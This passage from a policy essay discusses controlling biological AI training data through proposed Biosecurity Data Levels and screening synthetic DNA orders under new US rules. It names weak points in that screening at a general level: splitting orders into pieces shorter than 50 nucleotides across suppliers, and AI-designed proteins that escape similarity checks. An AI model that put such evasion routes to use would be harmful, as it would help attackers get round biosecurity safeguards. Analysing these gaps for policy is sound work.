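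Bloomfield and colleagues would control the data instead. They propose five Biosecurity Data Levels, numbered 0 to 4, for the data that AI developers use in training:

- Level 0 covers the vast majority of biological data, which would stay unrestricted.
- Level 1 covers the basic sequences and structures of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells.
- Level 2 covers data on traits such as which species a virus can infect, for virus families that could cause pandemics in animals.
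- Level 3 covers data on how human viruses spread, cause disease or escape immunity.
- Level 4 covers variants of potential pandemic viruses that are *worse* than the known natural ones in one of these ways.

Users of level 1 data would have to register, and the host would log what they did. At levels 3 and 4, researchers would bring their code to a secure computer and could take away only results that somebody had checked. The rules would apply only to new data, and officials would lift them for a pathogen causing a serious outbreak.

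There is some evidence that data matter this much. When the developers of ESM3 and another biological model, Evo 2, left out certain viral data, the models did worse on tasks involving those viruses. A team that included some of the same researchers then trained Evo 2 further on viruses that infect humans, and it became better at predicting variants of the Covid-19 virus that escape immunity. These results support the case for controlling data, but they also show that leaving data out of an open model gives little protection if anyone can put it back, and much viral data is already public. Bloomfield and colleagues add that some models predict how well viruses will do from sequences alone, and that they would have to revise the levels if this approach kept improving.

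The scheme would appeal to small developers mainly because its burden would fall largely on the laboratories that produce dangerous data. A six-person AI lab that used only level 0 data would have nothing to do, and the form could ask which levels it had used. The scientist in charge would classify the data before collecting any, ideally with a simple official tool. A committee would then check the classification by a guaranteed deadline. An independent board would write the rules and review the most worrying experiments, and scientists could appeal. Congress would pay for a secure computing platform, because small labs could not afford their own.

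The levels are still only a proposal, and no government appears to have adopted them as of December 2026.

### Checking DNA orders

Turning a computer design into a real pathogen usually means ordering synthetic DNA or printing it on a benchtop machine. Suppliers can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. These checks work whichever model produced the design, so they also cover designs from models whose developers are exempt from everything else.

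The United States tightened its rules on 5 November 2026. NTI explains that anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA), verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. A new benchtop machine must refuse any job that an approved screening system has not authorised. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will write the standards and test suppliers with mock attacks. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

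The new US rules on synthetic DNA do not cover private buyers. A supplier that sells only to them has little reason to pay for screening, and a startup could order from it without breaking any rule. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) relays further doubts that experts expressed to *Science*. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins said that the rules cover new benchtop machines but not the many already in laboratories, and that people can alter DNA without synthesising it from scratch. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but was unsure whether NIST would get the money to do its part.

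The 50-nucleotide limit is itself a de minimis exemption that an attacker could exploit. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology warned that someone could order many shorter pieces from different suppliers and join them. The EU's carbon levy prevents this kind of splitting by adding up each importer's shipments, but nobody would add up short DNA orders across suppliers.

AI may also weaken the screening. Rivera notes that a newly designed protein might do the same harm as a known toxin without resembling it, so a supplier checking for similar sequences would miss it. Carter and Butchello describe a study that tested whether AI tools could disguise dangerous sequences in this way. The researchers thought some of the resulting data and tools were too risky to publish openly, so they released them in tiers.

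Congress could extend screening to everyone. Life scientists, security experts and former officials called for mandatory screening in an open letter in June, reported in GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). A bill from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar would require screening by every supplier that sells to American customers, with audits and mock attacks, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) lists a bipartisan House bill, introduced on 31 August, as still in committee. NTI hopes Congress will combine the House and Senate bills and pass the result early in its next term, which begins in January.

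Better screening would reduce the value of regulating the models. If it stopped half of the attacks in the earlier example, covering a dangerous model would prevent $250,000 of expected harm instead of $500,000, and the net gain would fall from $350,000 to $100,000. The form would then break even if 2% of models were dangerous, the share assumed in the example, instead of 0.6%. A country with excellent screening could therefore justify a more generous exemption for biological tools, but not for narrow cyber models, because an attacker can exploit a flaw in a hospital's software without ordering anything.

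### Developers in other countries

Developers are scattered over many countries, so one country's form would reach only some of them. A government can demand the form from foreign labs too, but a lab that gives its model away has no sales to block and often no property to seize. In Basu and Dixit's economic model, no number of inspectors would deter a lab that lost nothing when caught.

A regulator could still use the published paper to fill in the form for a foreign model. If the model failed the hazard test, officials could ask the lab's funder or government to act, or approach the website that hosts the weights. Hugging Face, where many developers post their models, already lets them require users to register and accept a licence before downloading. A law could require such sites to ask for a completed form before hosting a model in a listed field, though a determined lab could post its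 model elsewhere.

Bloomfield and colleagues think data controls will work in the long run only if every country with major biology laboratories adopts similar ones, because open data cross borders easily. They expect countries to agree because none gains from spreading these abilities. That may be optimistic, since a country could agree about the danger and still hope to attract laboratories burdened by other countries' controls.

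DNA suppliers are easier to influence from abroad than university labs because they want foreign customers. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand, and suggests that American conditions on market access could spread screening to other countries without a treaty. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, write that the funder Sentinel Bio hopes that by 2030 more than 80% of companies that supply DNA or benchtop machines will screen both orders and customers, and 90% of suppliers will recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. They also want policies and disclosures to leave attackers unsure which companies don't screen, since up to a fifth might still not do so.
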